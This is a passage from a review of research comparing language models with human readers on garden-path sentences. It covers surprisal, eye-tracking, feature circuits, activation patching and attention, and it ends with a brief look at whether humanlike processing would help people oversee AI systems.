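Timkey, Dillon and Linzen give a simplified example from Huang and colleagues' 2024 benchmark. In the "fed" sentences, GPT-2's surprisal for "remained" and the next two words was about 4 bits higher in the misleading version. The filler sentences gave a slope of roughly 2 milliseconds per bit, which predicts a slowdown of about 8 milliseconds, but people took over 300 milliseconds longer.

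The benchmark confirmed an older finding with far more readers. Van Schijndel and Linzen established the procedure in 2021 and found that their models predicted some slowdown on misleading sentences, but far too little, and did not rank the sentences by difficulty as readers did. In 2022, Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen added a measure of how unexpected a word's grammatical role was, but the predicted slowdown was still too small.

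### Forward reading and rereading

Those studies used self-paced reading, which gives only one time per word. They could therefore show that surprisal missed most of the difficulty, but not which part it missed. Timkey and colleagues repeated the test on the benchmark's sentences, using an eye tracker. They kept 368 of the 424 participants, who each read 52 test sentences and 40 fillers. They excluded the other 56 for blinking too much or answering too many questions about the fillers incorrectly.

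To give surprisal a good chance, the researchers used 409 sets of surprisal estimates. The models included eight sizes of Pythia at 19 points in training, the GPT-2 and Mamba families, many recurrent networks, grammars that keep a limited number of parses, and models that randomly forget part of the context.

If a reader's eyes moved right when they first left a word, the time spent on the word counted as forward reading time. If they moved left, the researchers recorded both the time spent on the word until then and the go-past time. The researchers also compared how often people went back. The table shows the effect of the misleading version, averaged over the three kinds of sentence. The predictions come from whichever model predicted the largest effect among those that best fitted the fillers in each family.

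| Measure | Word | People | Largest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | Disambiguating word | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Forward reading time | Next word | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Rate of going back | Disambiguating word | +92% | +8% |
| Rate of going back | Next word | +102% | +21% |
| Go-past time when the eyes go back | Disambiguating word | 313 ms | 29 ms |
| Go-past time when the eyes go back | Next word | 584 ms | 29 ms |

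Surprisal predicts about the right slowdown when people read on. When they go back to earlier words, it predicts a twentieth of the effect at the next word, and three of the model families predict a small effect in the wrong direction. In the misleading sentences, people also spent 51 milliseconds longer on a word just before going back, but the largest predicted increase was 6 milliseconds.

The match in forward reading is less precise than it looks. The plausible range for the 17 milliseconds is 6 to 27, and in sentences like the "fed" example, people slowed down by 33 milliseconds at the word after the disambiguating one, where GPT-2 predicted 11. A formal comparison still gave moderate to strong evidence that surprisal is enough to account for forward reading. But in many forward trials, readers may have found the right structure from the start or never noticed a problem. If so, the match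 provides little evidence about how people cope with being misled.

A similar split appeared in sentences without a classic garden path. "The bus driver who the kids followed" is harder than "the bus driver who followed the kids", perhaps because readers expect a verb after "who". At "the", forward reading slowed by 17 milliseconds, close to GPT-2's prediction of 14. But people went back from "kids" 154% more often than from the same word in the easier version, while the largest predicted increase was 24%. The returns took only about 100 milliseconds longer there, so the extreme go-past times seem specific to garden-path sentences.

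Larger and longer-trained models are better at predicting text, but they predicted smaller garden-path effects, which extends inverse scaling to these sentences. The models with imperfect memory did no better than the others.

### How surprising would the word have to be?

Perhaps the models give the disambiguating word too high a probability, and a better set of probabilities would explain the rereading. Timkey and colleagues calculated how far off the probabilities would have to be. They took the most favourable slope they could justify for go-past time, 12.4 milliseconds per bit, and the low end of the plausible range for the effect at the next word, 419 milliseconds:

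$$\frac{419\ \text{ms}}{12.4\ \text{ms per bit}} \approx 34\ \text{bits}$$

(Their results section gives the low end as 441 milliseconds, which would require almost 36 bits.) A 34-bit difference means the word is 2^34, or about 17 billion, times as probable in the control as in the misleading version. The largest surprisal that the model with this slope gave any word in the test sentences was 25 bits. Even if the word were certain in the control and had a surprisal of 25 bits in the misleading version, the predicted effect would be only 25 × 12.4 = 310 milliseconds.

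This calculation assumes that every bit of surprisal adds the same reading time. If reading time rises more steeply for very surprising words, a smaller difference in surprisal might explain the slowdown. To test this without assuming a particular curve, the researchers sorted the misleading sentences into four groups by GPT-2's surprisal for the disambiguating word. They matched each group with filler words in the same range of surprisal and at about the same position in the sentence. When surprisal was between 12 and 15 bits, go-past times on the following word, where the effect was stronger, averaged 802 milliseconds in the fillers and 1,840 in the misleading sentences. Any curve based on surprisal alone would predict about the same time for both, so no curve fits both. Differences in word length and frequency did not explain the gap.

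Surprisal might still explain the rereading, because the comparison uses GPT-2's probabilities, and two words with 13 bits of surprisal in GPT-2 might be very unequally surprising to a person. Timkey and colleagues answer that the models' probabilities seem about right for forward reading. Their answer is good because the slopes for forward reading time and go-past time were similar in size. A model that assigned enough extra surprisal to explain the rereading would also predict a forward slowdown far above 17 milliseconds.

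A more specific version of the idea that the probabilities are wrong is that people may keep only one or two analyses of a sentence in mind, while a model weighs many, including the right one. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested this by limiting the number of parses in recurrent neural network grammars, using the benchmark's self-paced reading times. The predicted garden-path effect was largest with about two to ten parses. It was smallest with a single parse, because the parses were then so poor that "remained" was about equally unexpected in both versions.

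No limit on the parses brought the prediction near the human effect. The researchers then removed every parse with the correct structure, so that the model had to follow the wrong one, and the predictions still fell far short. "Remained" is ungrammatical on the wrong parse, but the model still gives it too high a probability, and limiting the parses can't fix that. The limits that produced the largest garden-path effects also made the model fit the filler sentences worse, which is evidence against readers having a single fixed limit.

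Zhou and colleagues tested their measure of syntactic belief updates on the same benchmark. Their parser assigns probabilities to possible syntactic trees for the whole sentence, with blanks for the unread words, much as readers in the experiment saw dashes. They compare the probabilities before a word, $q$, with those after it, $p$, using a family of measures called Rényi divergences:

$$D_\alpha(p\,\|\,q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log_2 \sum_T p(T)\left(\frac{p(T)}{q(T)}\right)^{\alpha-1}$$

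As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence from Levy's derivation. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the trees whose probability rises most. Suppose "remained" lowers the probability of the wrong tree from 0.9 to 0.1 and raises that of the right tree from 0.1 to 0.9. The update is then about 2.5 bits as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and 3.0 bits at $\alpha = 2$.

Of the measures compared, only this one ranked the three sentence types in the same order as the human data, even with a slope taken from the filler sentences. Larger values of $\alpha$ brought the predicted slowdowns closer to the human ones, but the predictions were still too small. The correct order is modest evidence, because three types can be ordered in only six ways. The measure was also no better than the alternatives at predicting which sentences *within* a type people find hardest.

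### Later layers come closer

These predictions all used a model's final output. In *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*, Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) asked whether an inner layer would do better on the benchmark. They applied the logit lens to 19 GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models and repeated the filler procedure with the surprisals from every layer.

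Early layers, which fit self-paced reading of ordinary prose best, predicted almost no difference between the misleading sentences and their controls. Later layers predicted larger slowdowns, but every layer of every model underestimated the slowdown in human readers. The tuned lens gave the same pattern for the models that have one. The researchers suggest that early layers depend too heavily on neighbouring words. For example, the misleading sentence and its control both contain "the lamb remained", which is an ordinary sequence of words.

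They also measured the log-likelihood gain directly, for the five words around the point of disambiguation. In the misleading sentences, deeper layers tended to fit reading times better in 88 of 95 combinations of model and sentence type (there are five types, including two further types of difficult sentence). With the largest Pythia and sentences like the one with "fed", the correlation between depth and gain was 0.88 in the misleading version and −0.83 in the control. With sentences like the one with "attacked", however, it was about 0.8 in both versions. Each comparison rests on only about 120 averaged reading times, so the pattern is more convincing across all the models than for any one of them.

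Kuribayashi and colleagues propose that people normally read in a shallow way, like a model's early layers, and switch to deeper processing when a sentence requires it. They connect the later layers with slow processes such as reanalysis. The connection is doubtful, because the surprisal of "remained" at any layer comes from the model's state at "lamb", before the model has received "remained". The late layers therefore can't contain a repair that this word sets off, only a better forecast that takes more of the sentence into account. A transformer also runs all its layers on every word, and has nothing that corresponds to switching.

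The researchers then tried the change in predictions between the first and last layers as a measure of effort. It improved the fit to reading times in many conditions, but it predicted a slowdown of less than 10 milliseconds for the misleading sentences.

### Training a model to match the slowdown

Yoshida and colleagues object that these failures concern only the models tried so far, while the number of possible models is unlimited. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on garden-path reading times to show that surprisal from at least one language model can explain most of the slowdown.

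The training procedure followed the same logic as the filler test. At each step, the researchers estimated the slope from words outside the critical region, used it to predict reading times both inside and outside that region, and adjusted GPT-2 to reduce the errors. A penalty kept the slope near its original value. Without the penalty, training lowered the surprisals outside the critical region, which made the slope steeper and inflated the predicted slowdown. The test sentences shared no ambiguous verbs or critical words with the training sentences, and the final test used a slope estimated from separate fillers.

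The improvement also carried over between sentence types. After training on only the "fed" type, the model's predicted slowdown rose from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds for the "found" type and from 18.1 to 48.9 for the "attacked" type. Judging by the percentages the researchers report for the original GPT-2, the new predictions are roughly 100% and 40% of the human slowdown, respectively. They see this as a sign that the model learned something general about garden paths. But it might have learned something simpler, since in all three types a verb follows a noun phrase that seemed to complete the clause. A model that lowered the probability of such verbs, except after cues like "that" or a comma, would show the same transfer.

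Fine-tuning made GPT-2 somewhat worse at its original task, though it remained a working language model. Its perplexity on Natural Stories rose from 53 to 80, an increase of about 0.6 bits per word, and its accuracy on a grammar test fell from 82% to 80%.

The existence proof refutes the claim that no set of next-word probabilities could reproduce the slowdown in self-paced reading, but it doesn't show that improbable words cause the slowdown. Cotterell points out that any repair set off by "remained" depends on that word and its context, just as a probability does. A model fitted to reading times can therefore include the time readers spend on repair in its probabilities. The fine-tuned surprisals might combine how unexpected a word is with how much work it causes, and we can't separate the two from the fit alone.

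Eye movements would be a harder test, which Yoshida and colleagues did not attempt. The same surprisals would have to predict a slowdown of about 17 milliseconds when people read on and several hundred when they go back. The slopes for the two measures are similar, so I don't expect one surprisal value per word to predict both.

Yoshida and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out reanalysis, which could still be true at the algorithmic level. Reanalysis conflicts with surprisal theory only if the theory also includes the claim that readers actually hold the competing structures in mind with those probabilities, because a reader who already has the right structure doesn't need to rebuild it.

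### Rereading as repair

On the rival account, the large slowdown is the time that some readers, but not all, spend correcting an error. Paape, Linzen and Vasishth (2026), in *Deconstructing sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms*, turned this into a statistical model. In each trial, the reader may or may not be attentive, and may or may not adopt the wrong structure. A misled reader either rereads or repairs the analysis silently, and the repair may fail. Each event has a probability, and several add time.

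The researchers estimated these quantities from six experiments that used eye tracking, the Maze task and two kinds of self-paced reading, one of which lets people return to earlier words. They used reading times, rereading, judgements of grammaticality and answers to comprehension questions. For instance, if someone reads "While the team trained the striker wondered" and answers "yes" to "Did the team train the striker?", they may not have corrected their initial misreading.

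According to the estimates, attentive readers take the wrong structure in 18% to 20% of control trials, and the misleading version raises that probability by 42 to 55 percentage points. Being misled adds only 11 to 18 milliseconds by itself, but silent repair adds 441 to 494. An average doesn't show this difference. If 45 extra readers in 100 make a repair that takes 470 milliseconds, the average slowdown is about 210 milliseconds, although the other 55 take no extra time.

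On held-out data, the repair model improved the total log predictive density, a measure related to the log-likelihood gain, by 9,113 over a baseline without surprisal. GPT-2's surprisal improved it by 2,191, and the two together improved it by 9,452. The repair model did best on trials with rereading or long reading times, as the account predicts. But the comparison favored the repair model, which was given information about which sentences were misleading and allowed for several kinds of trial, while the surprisal model assumed only one. A closer comparison would let surprisal determine how likely a reader is to be misled and keep everything else the same.

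The long delay from silent repair is also hard to reconcile with the eye-tracking results. If most misled readers spent more than 400 milliseconds silently repairing the sentence before reading on, forward reading times should have risen by much more than 17 milliseconds. The results probably differ because about 2,160 of the 2,480 readers in the six experiments could not go back, so any repair had to be silent. Readers who can see the whole sentence may look back instead.

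Researchers don't yet know what triggers a repair. Timkey and colleagues mention as possible triggers a conflict between two interpretations, a failure to retrieve an earlier word from memory, and the discovery that no remaining analysis fits. They also cite a study that recorded eye movements and brain potentials together. Words that made no sense at the end of a sentence produced an N400 whether or not the reader looked back at earlier words, but they also produced a large P600 when the reader did look back. This is consistent with readers doing some extra processing for every unexpected word and more when interpretation fails.

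A language model could still contribute to such an account. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen suggest that surprisal might measure the routine processing difficulty, and that a sudden spike in it might signal the need for a repair. Researchers would then need a separate estimate of how long the repair takes.

### Which claims fail

The results most clearly contradict the claim that a released model's surprisals account for all the difficulty of reading, with each bit adding a fixed amount of reading time. This claim fails for all 409 sets of estimates, and for GPT-2 it fails even if the time added per bit can vary. The claim that the models fall short only because they consider too many parses also fails for the grammars used to test it. No single layer matches human reading, at least with the two lenses, because the early layers that fit ordinary prose show almost no garden-path effect.

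The forward reading times still give some support to the weaker claim that a model such as GPT-2 predicts the next word roughly as people do when reading goes smoothly.

The results do not show whether a model revises its own analysis of the sentence. GPT-2's surprisal for "remained" is fixed before the model processes that word. If the model then drops the reading in which the girl attacked the lamb, the change can appear only in its states from "remained" onwards and in its predictions for later words. Readers' eye movements can't reveal that change, so researchers would have to look for features in those states that represent each reading, and then change those features.

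## Checking a match by intervening on the model

A researcher who intervenes on a model needs a hypothesis about which component to change and how the output should respond. Theories of human reading can supply one. For instance, psycholinguists disagree about how many analyses of an ambiguous sentence a reader keeps in mind. Serial accounts allow one at a time, while parallel accounts allow several, some weighted more than others. Psycholinguists also disagree about how readers recover from a wrong analysis. Readers might repair it, or discard it and build a new one from the words, which is reanalysis in the narrow sense.

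In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2025) turned these accounts into predictions about language models. The table applies their predictions to the sentence about the lamb. A feature here is a part of the model's state that represents one property, such as being the object of a verb.

| Account of readers | Corresponding prediction for a model |
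|---|---|
| Serial | At "lamb", features for only one reading are active |
| Parallel | At "lamb", features for both readings are active |
| Repair | After "remained", the output depends on the subject or object features computed earlier |
| Reanalysis | After "remained", the output depends on newly computed syntactic features, with only word-level information taken from earlier |

### Dividing a state into features

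It is hard to find such features by looking at the numbers in a state one by one, because a single number often responds to unrelated things. Hanna and Mueller cite one that responds to song meanings, objects in containers and historical dates. They therefore used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a state as a combination of a few features from a long list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

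$x$ is the state, $f$ lists how active each feature is, and $\hat{x}$ is the state rebuilt from the features. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most of $f$ at zero. A state in Pythia-70m has 512 numbers, and each of its autoencoders has 32,768 features. At "lamb", $f$ might contain 0.4 for a feature active on objects, 0.9 for one active on animal names, and zero for almost all the others. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active, so the label is their interpretation.

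An active feature, like a successful probe, shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses that information, one can set the feature to zero and see how much the output changes. This change is the feature's indirect effect. Hanna and Mueller measured the output by comparing two continuations of "After the politician signed the bill". A comma implies that the politician signed the bill, while "was" makes the bill the subject of a new clause. Their measure $m$ is the probability of the comma minus the probability of "was".

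Suppose these probabilities are 0.20 and 0.05, so that $m$ is 0.15. If switching off an object feature changes them to 0.08 and 0.10, $m$ falls to −0.02, and the indirect effect has a size of 0.17. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so Hanna and Mueller estimated the effects from slopes:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = a \times \text{average of } \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

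The slope measures how fast $m$ changes with the feature's activation $a$. They averaged it over about ten values of $a$ between zero and the actual activation, because the slope can change over that range. The features with the largest estimated effects and the connections between them form a feature circuit.

### Reversing the preferred reading

Hanna and Mueller adapted 72 garden-path sentences, 24 of each of the three types in the reading-time benchmark. For each beginning, they wrote one version that requires the misleading reading ("rejected the bill") and one that excludes it ("arrived the bill"). They tested Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b, a model with about two billion parameters, because published autoencoders were available for both.

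Both models shifted probability towards the continuation that the verb allowed. With the ambiguous verb, they preferred the object reading in sentences like "signed the bill" but not in sentences like "The guitarist knew the song". This is consistent with people having less difficulty with the "knew" type. Hanna and Mueller left the "fed" type out of the main feature analysis because Pythia gave both test continuations a low probability.

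Hanna and Mueller labelled every feature in Pythia's circuit by hand, 65 for the "signed" type and 155 for the "knew" type. Most features in the lower layers detect a single word. One responds only to "the", which fits both readings equally well, yet such features still affected the model's preference. In the upper layers, many features detect subjects, objects or places where a subordinate clause could end. Others have no clear meaning.

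Hanna and Mueller then clamped features, which means fixing them at chosen values while the model runs. In the "signed" sentences, at "bill", they set the subject features to 2.0 and the object and end-of-clause features to zero. At the verb, they set the end-of-clause features to 2.0. Pythia then gave "was" a higher probability than the comma. The opposite kind of change made its predictions favor the object reading in the "knew" sentences. Clamping the same number of random features had no effect. The reversal also occurred on about 15,900 further sentences.

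This is close to the test needed to support a causal claim about the lamb sentence. In Pythia-70m, features that represent the noun as an object help make the new-clause continuation less likely. However, the clamps were strong. The features for each reading had average activations between 0.27 and 0.41 on ambiguous sentences, so a value of 2.0 is about five to seven times the usual level. The experiment also changed several groups at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

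In Gemma, clamping reversed the preference for the "knew" type by raising the probability of the object continuation from 5 in a million to 4 in a thousand and lowering that of "was" to one in a billion. But almost all the probability was now on other continuations, so Gemma may not have switched to a coherent object reading.

### How much the circuits explain

A circuit can contain features that matter and still leave out most of what produces the behaviour. To check this, Hanna and Mueller switched off the features outside the circuit, except in the lowest layers, and calculated a faithfulness score:

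$$F = \text{average over sentences of } \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{no features})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{no features})}$$

In the faithfulness score, $m$ is the difference between the two continuations' logits, which the model converts into probabilities. If $m$ is 2 in the full model and 0 with no features, a circuit with an $m$ of 0.4 has a faithfulness of 0.20. A circuit that reproduces the full preference has a faithfulness of 1.

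| Model | "Signed" type | "Knew" type |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 3.48 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.23 | 0.07 |

A score of 3.48 means that the circuit's output differs from the no-feature output by about three and a half times as much as the full model's does, which is no better than a score of 1. Hanna and Mueller think they missed many features that promote the misleading reading and would have moved the output in the opposite direction. Since the score averages ratios, a few sentences with a denominator close to zero could also inflate it. Getting near 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand.

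The clamping results still hold despite this problem, because they show the effect of the chosen features in the full model. But the scores rule out the stronger claim that these circuits explain how the models choose between readings. We don't know how much of the preference comes from syntactic features and how much from word detectors or unlabelled features.

The autoencoders may also misrepresent how the model parses a sentence, since they divide up each token's state separately. *Priors in Time* (2025) compared 50 garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, with controls such as "The sailors man the boat". The relations between the autoencoder's codes for different parts of the sentence differed sharply between the ambiguous sentences and the controls. Another method isolates the part of a state that is predictable from earlier tokens, and that part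 hardly differed. If the model relies on the predictable part to parse, autoencoder features may make its analysis look less stable than it is.

### One reading or two

On the ambiguous sentences, more than half of Pythia's features for each reading were active. Hanna and Mueller also trained a probe to detect whether the noun depends on the verb, and it gave some probability to each answer in nearly every layer. They conclude that the model represents both readings at once, as parallel accounts say readers do.

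The probe is weak evidence because it also gave some probability to both answers on most of the unambiguous sentences, where the verb allows only one. The indirect effects are more convincing because subject features made "was" more likely and object features made the comma more likely on the same ambiguous sentences.

There is a simple reason to expect this from a language model. As Timkey, Dillon and Linzen explain, the best prediction of the next word $w$ averages over every possible parse $s$ of the words so far:

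$$P(w \mid \text{words so far}) = \sum_s P(w \mid s, \text{words so far})\,P(s \mid \text{words so far})$$

Suppose "the lamb" has a 0.9 probability of being an object, and "remained" can follow only if it isn't. A model that drops the less likely parse will sometimes be badly wrong about the next word, so training favours keeping both. This doesn't show how many parses people keep, because people have other limits and goals besides predicting the next word.

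### Misreadings that linger

People often hold on to a wrong reading of a sentence after they finish it. Christianson and colleagues showed this in 2001 with sentences like "While the man hunted the deer ran through the woods". *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that readers wrongly answered "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?" about 60% of the time. Yet nearly 90% of the time they also said that the deer ran through the woods. They had worked out that the deer was the subject of "ran" without fully giving up the earlier interpretation.

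Li and colleagues put such questions to four language models. LLaMA-2, GPT-2 and Flan-T5 accepted the misreading less often when the sentence contained the disambiguating comma, as people do. LLaMA-2's accuracy was closest to that of people. A general tendency to answer "yes" could explain some of the wrong answers, but not the effect of the comma. A parse probe on GPT-2 detected a shift from the wrong structure to the right one in only 4 of 24 sentences without the comma and 12 of 24 with it. These comparisons show a resemblance between the models and people, but they do not test whether the earlier parse produces the models' answers.

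Hanna and Mueller tested that causal link in Gemma, since Pythia did no better than chance on the questions. They found the features that most affected Gemma's choice between "yes" and "no", and measured overlap as the number of features in both circuits divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0% for the "knew" type and 0.2% for the "signed" type, which is equivalent to one shared feature in 500. The features that mattered for the answers had little to do with syntax. Some promote "yes" and are active on phrases such as "of course".

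Switching off the parsing features had little effect on Gemma's accuracy. Gemma answered 34 of 48 questions about the "signed" type correctly, and 34 or 35 with ten of the features that favoured one reading or the other switched off. The largest changes, to 29 and 38, came from switching off features found with the "fed" type, a result that no account predicts.

Hanna and Mueller conclude that Gemma neither repairs its earlier analysis nor builds a new syntactic one when it answers. The first claim has some support, at least for the strongest features. But their Gemma circuits had faithfulness scores of only 0.07 and 0.23, so the real overlap could be larger. Showing that no new syntactic features exist is even harder, as Hanna and Mueller acknowledge. In people, too, we can't tell from a wrong "yes" whether the reader consulted a parse or just thought that hunters tend to hunt deer.

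### Traces in the next sentence

An abandoned analysis can also influence how people complete a later sentence. In 2006, van Gompel and colleagues asked people to read a sentence like the one about the deer and then complete "While the nurse washed". Participants gave "washed" an object in 33.6% of completions, compared with 29.1% after reading a version with a comma. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) tests whether language models do the same and which of their states are responsible.

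Later text has access both to the states at "the deer", which "ran" can't change, and to the states from "ran" onwards, which can represent the corrected analysis. Ding measured $L$, the log-odds that a model continues the next sentence with "washed the baby," rather than "washed, the baby". Since the first sentence could also affect $L$ through its punctuation or its verb, Ding compared four versions:

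$$A = (L_{\text{hunted}} - L_{\text{slept}}) - (L_{\text{hunted,}} - L_{\text{slept,}})$$

"Slept" can't take an object, so $A$ measures only the effect that requires both a missing comma and a verb like "hunted". $A$ was positive in all 22 models and averaged 0.72 in natural-log units, which means the odds of an object roughly doubled. The effect was only about a third larger for a sentence in which the deer really is the object.

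Ding then used activation patching, which replaces states from one sentence with states from another. In nine models, Ding replaced the states at "the deer" with those from the version with a comma, where the deer is already a subject, and had the model recompute the rest of the sentence. This left 37% of the effect on average, and almost none in the two largest models, which have 32 and 70 billion parameters. Replacing the states at "ran into the woods" left all of it. When the new states came from the same misleading sentence after an unrelated opening, 70% to 111% of the effect remained, so the replacement itself caused little disruption.

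Patching has an advantage over clamping here because the model itself produced the new states while reading a real sentence. By Hanna and Mueller's criterion for repair, the model relies on an analysis computed before the disambiguation when it processes later text, but it uses that analysis without correcting it. This fits the view that misreadings linger in people because two representations compete. But it doesn't explain the models' answers to questions. In the ten models that could answer the control questions, sentences that led to more wrong answers didn't leave a stronger trace (correlations between −0.30 and 0.15), which agrees with the small overlap in Gemma.

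Whether the models match people depends on the controls. With the plain comparison that van Gompel and colleagues used, seven of the eight Llama and Qwen models tested showed the opposite of the human effect. After a garden-path sentence, they often wrote another garden-path sentence without a comma, in up to 29% of completions. When those completions were excluded, all 12 models tested showed an effect in the same direction as people. Punctuation couldn't affect the count in the human experiment because participants spoke their completions aloud.

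Other causal studies go beyond garden paths. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) examines sentences in which a phrase appears away from the position where we interpret it, as in "What did the girl attack?". *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses interventions to study syntax across languages.

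### Attention as memory retrieval

Much of the work linking model components to theories of reading concerns attention. According to cue-based retrieval theory, people can keep only about one to three items in focus, so at a verb they have to retrieve the subject from memory. The verb supplies cues, such as "subject" and "plural", and they retrieve the item that best matches. Similar items can interfere. In "The key to the cabinets are on the table", "key" matches the "subject" cue and "cabinets" matches the "plural" cue. People read "are" faster here than in "The key to the cabinet are on the table", perhaps because they sometimes retrieve "cabinets" and miss the error.

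An attention head works in a similar way. The current token produces a query, which the head compares with a key for each available token. Tokens that match better get more weight, and the head returns a weighted average of the information stored with them. Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, found that GPT-2's surprisals predict the faster reading of "are" after "cabinets". They also proposed measuring interference by how widely a head spreads its weights $a_j$, which is the entropy

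$$H = -\sum_j a_j \log_2 a_j$$

With two nouns, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47 bits, and equal weights give 1 bit.

The smallest GPT-2, however, has 144 attention heads, while the theory allows only one or two retrievals per word. Ryu and Lewis analysed a few heads that tracked the relevant grammatical relations. Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, show that the results depend heavily on which head is chosen. One of these heads showed interference from nouns that matched the verb in number but not from nouns that matched it in meaning, and another showed the reverse.

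Timkey and Linzen therefore built a recurrent network with a single head. They compared it with an experiment in which people judged whether a verb could continue a phrase. "The drawer with the knife really cuts" is as implausible as "The drawer with the handle really cuts", but people accept it more often. As the predicted rate of rejection, Timkey and Linzen used the subject's share of the attention:

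$$\frac{\text{attention to "drawer"}}{\text{attention to "drawer"} + \text{attention to "knife"}}$$

The share fell when the other noun matched the verb in number or meaning, and so did the human rejection rate. But even without a matching noun, the share was only 0.53 to 0.56, while people rejected the verb 75% to 90% of the time. The share also predicted stronger interference from number than from meaning, a difference people didn't show.

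Networks trained without the attention mechanism predicted text worse, so attention contributes to prediction. This doesn't show that the weight on "knife" makes the model treat "cuts" as acceptable. The weights at "cuts" also come too late to affect the surprisal of "cuts". To test the causal claim, one could move weight from "knife" to "drawer" and check whether the predictions for the following words change. Timkey and Linzen suggest using causal methods to test whether the network uses features such as "subject".

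Later evidence for the analogy is also mostly correlational. In *Using Transformer Language Models to Integrate Surprisal, Entropy, and Working Memory Retrieval* (2022), Ryu and Lewis report that attention entropy predicts reading times independently of surprisal. *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025) finds that attention over syntactic structures predicts self-paced reading times better than an ordinary transformer's attention, and that each contributes to the prediction when both are included. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) extends the approach to more languages, but takes its attention weights from models that also process later words, which a reader hasn't reached yet.

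Experiments that change a model's memory complicate the analogy with human memory. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that large language models show limits on working-memory tasks that a two-layer transformer can learn perfectly, so the attention mechanism alone doesn't explain those limits. When Thamma and Heilbron built humanlike forgetting into attention, the model predicted reading times less well.

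### Four possible outcomes

A comparison with people and an intervention test different parts of a claim, so they can come out differently.

| | The intervention has the predicted effect | The intervention doesn't have the predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| **The human data fit** | The component helps produce behaviour that resembles people's on this measure | The quantity can predict human data, but the proposed mechanism lacks support |
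| **The human data don't fit** | The claim about the model stands, but the model isn't humanlike on this measure | There is no reason to keep the claim for this model and measure |

Ding's result comes closest to having both kinds of support. It doesn't show that people store the abandoned analysis in the same way, but it suggests an experiment with readers. Researchers would keep the misleading beginning of a sentence fixed and vary only how surprising its continuation is. If only a lasting trace of the old analysis affects later reading, people should read the next garden-path sentence equally fast in every condition. If they learn from the error, they should read it faster after a more surprising continuation.

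Interventions on Pythia support a causal role for the subject and object features that Hanna and Mueller identified, although language models greatly underpredict the time people spend rereading the kind of sentences they studied. Attention entropy fits human data, but it has not yet been tested by intervention, so its causal role in the model is unknown. Researchers can still use it to predict reading times. Aoyama and Wilcox switched off individual attention heads and found no reliable link between a head's behavior and how switching it off changed the model's fit to reading times.

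A failed intervention counts against a claim only if it changed the information the claim is about. In each of seven models, Ding trained a probe to tell whether "the deer" was a subject or an object. The probes were right 96% to 99% of the time on sentences with a comma, which were not in the training data. But moving the states along the probe's direction, towards "subject", weakened the trace of the old analysis more than random changes did in only three of the models. Replacing the whole state had shown that the other four do use the noun's role, so the probe intervention alone could have misled a researcher about them.

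## Judging what humanlike processing would mean for oversight

Ding's experiments suggest that a language model can hold on to an abandoned reading much as people do. This resemblance may or may not help with oversight, which is people's ability to understand an AI system, predict what it will do and correct it when it goes wrong. The relevant experiments measure misreadings, brain activity and people's expectations of models, so any conclusion about oversight requires further inference.

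### Why humanlike processing might help

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research agenda, calls humans an attractive model for safe AI because they cope with unfamiliar situations, explore the world safely and can cooperate. It considers several approaches, including fine-tuning AI systems on brain data. These hopes go far beyond reading, but two narrower arguments also apply to reading.

Humanlike processing could help overseers foresee errors, because people have a lifetime of practice at predicting other people's mistakes. If a model misread the lamb sentence for the same reason a person does, an overseer could guess that it would misread other sentences with a missing comma, and could add the commas.

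Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such guesses about models. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to another question, and asked again. They then evaluated models by their accuracy on the questions people would choose to give them:

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\,t(x, f(x))$$

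Here $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of question $x$ among those that people give model $f$, and $t$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the paper's example, two models are perfect at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who gives the first model only arithmetic gets no wrong answers. A user who sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects, and if the questions are evenly divided, a third of the answers will be wrong. The second model is at least as good on every question, but it does worse in use because it lacks an ability that people expect from its other abilities.

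Vafa and colleagues used almost 19,000 judgements to estimate how well people's expectations fit models of different sizes. Larger models did better when mistakes mattered little. They did worse when mistakes were serious, because people became overconfident about the largest models after a short interaction. This supports the argument for predictable abilities, although the study concerns which questions a model can answer, not how it reads.

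The other argument is that explanations in human terms would more often be faithful. A feature label such as "subject" is more likely to be right if the model uses categories of that kind. This is a conjecture. Hanna and Mueller's interventions on Pythia are consistent with it for some features, but other features in the same circuits had no clear meaning.

### The same errors for the same reasons?

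*When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and models to find out why garden-path sentences are hard. Participants and models read sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" and then answered questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" The study varied three possible causes of a wrong "yes".

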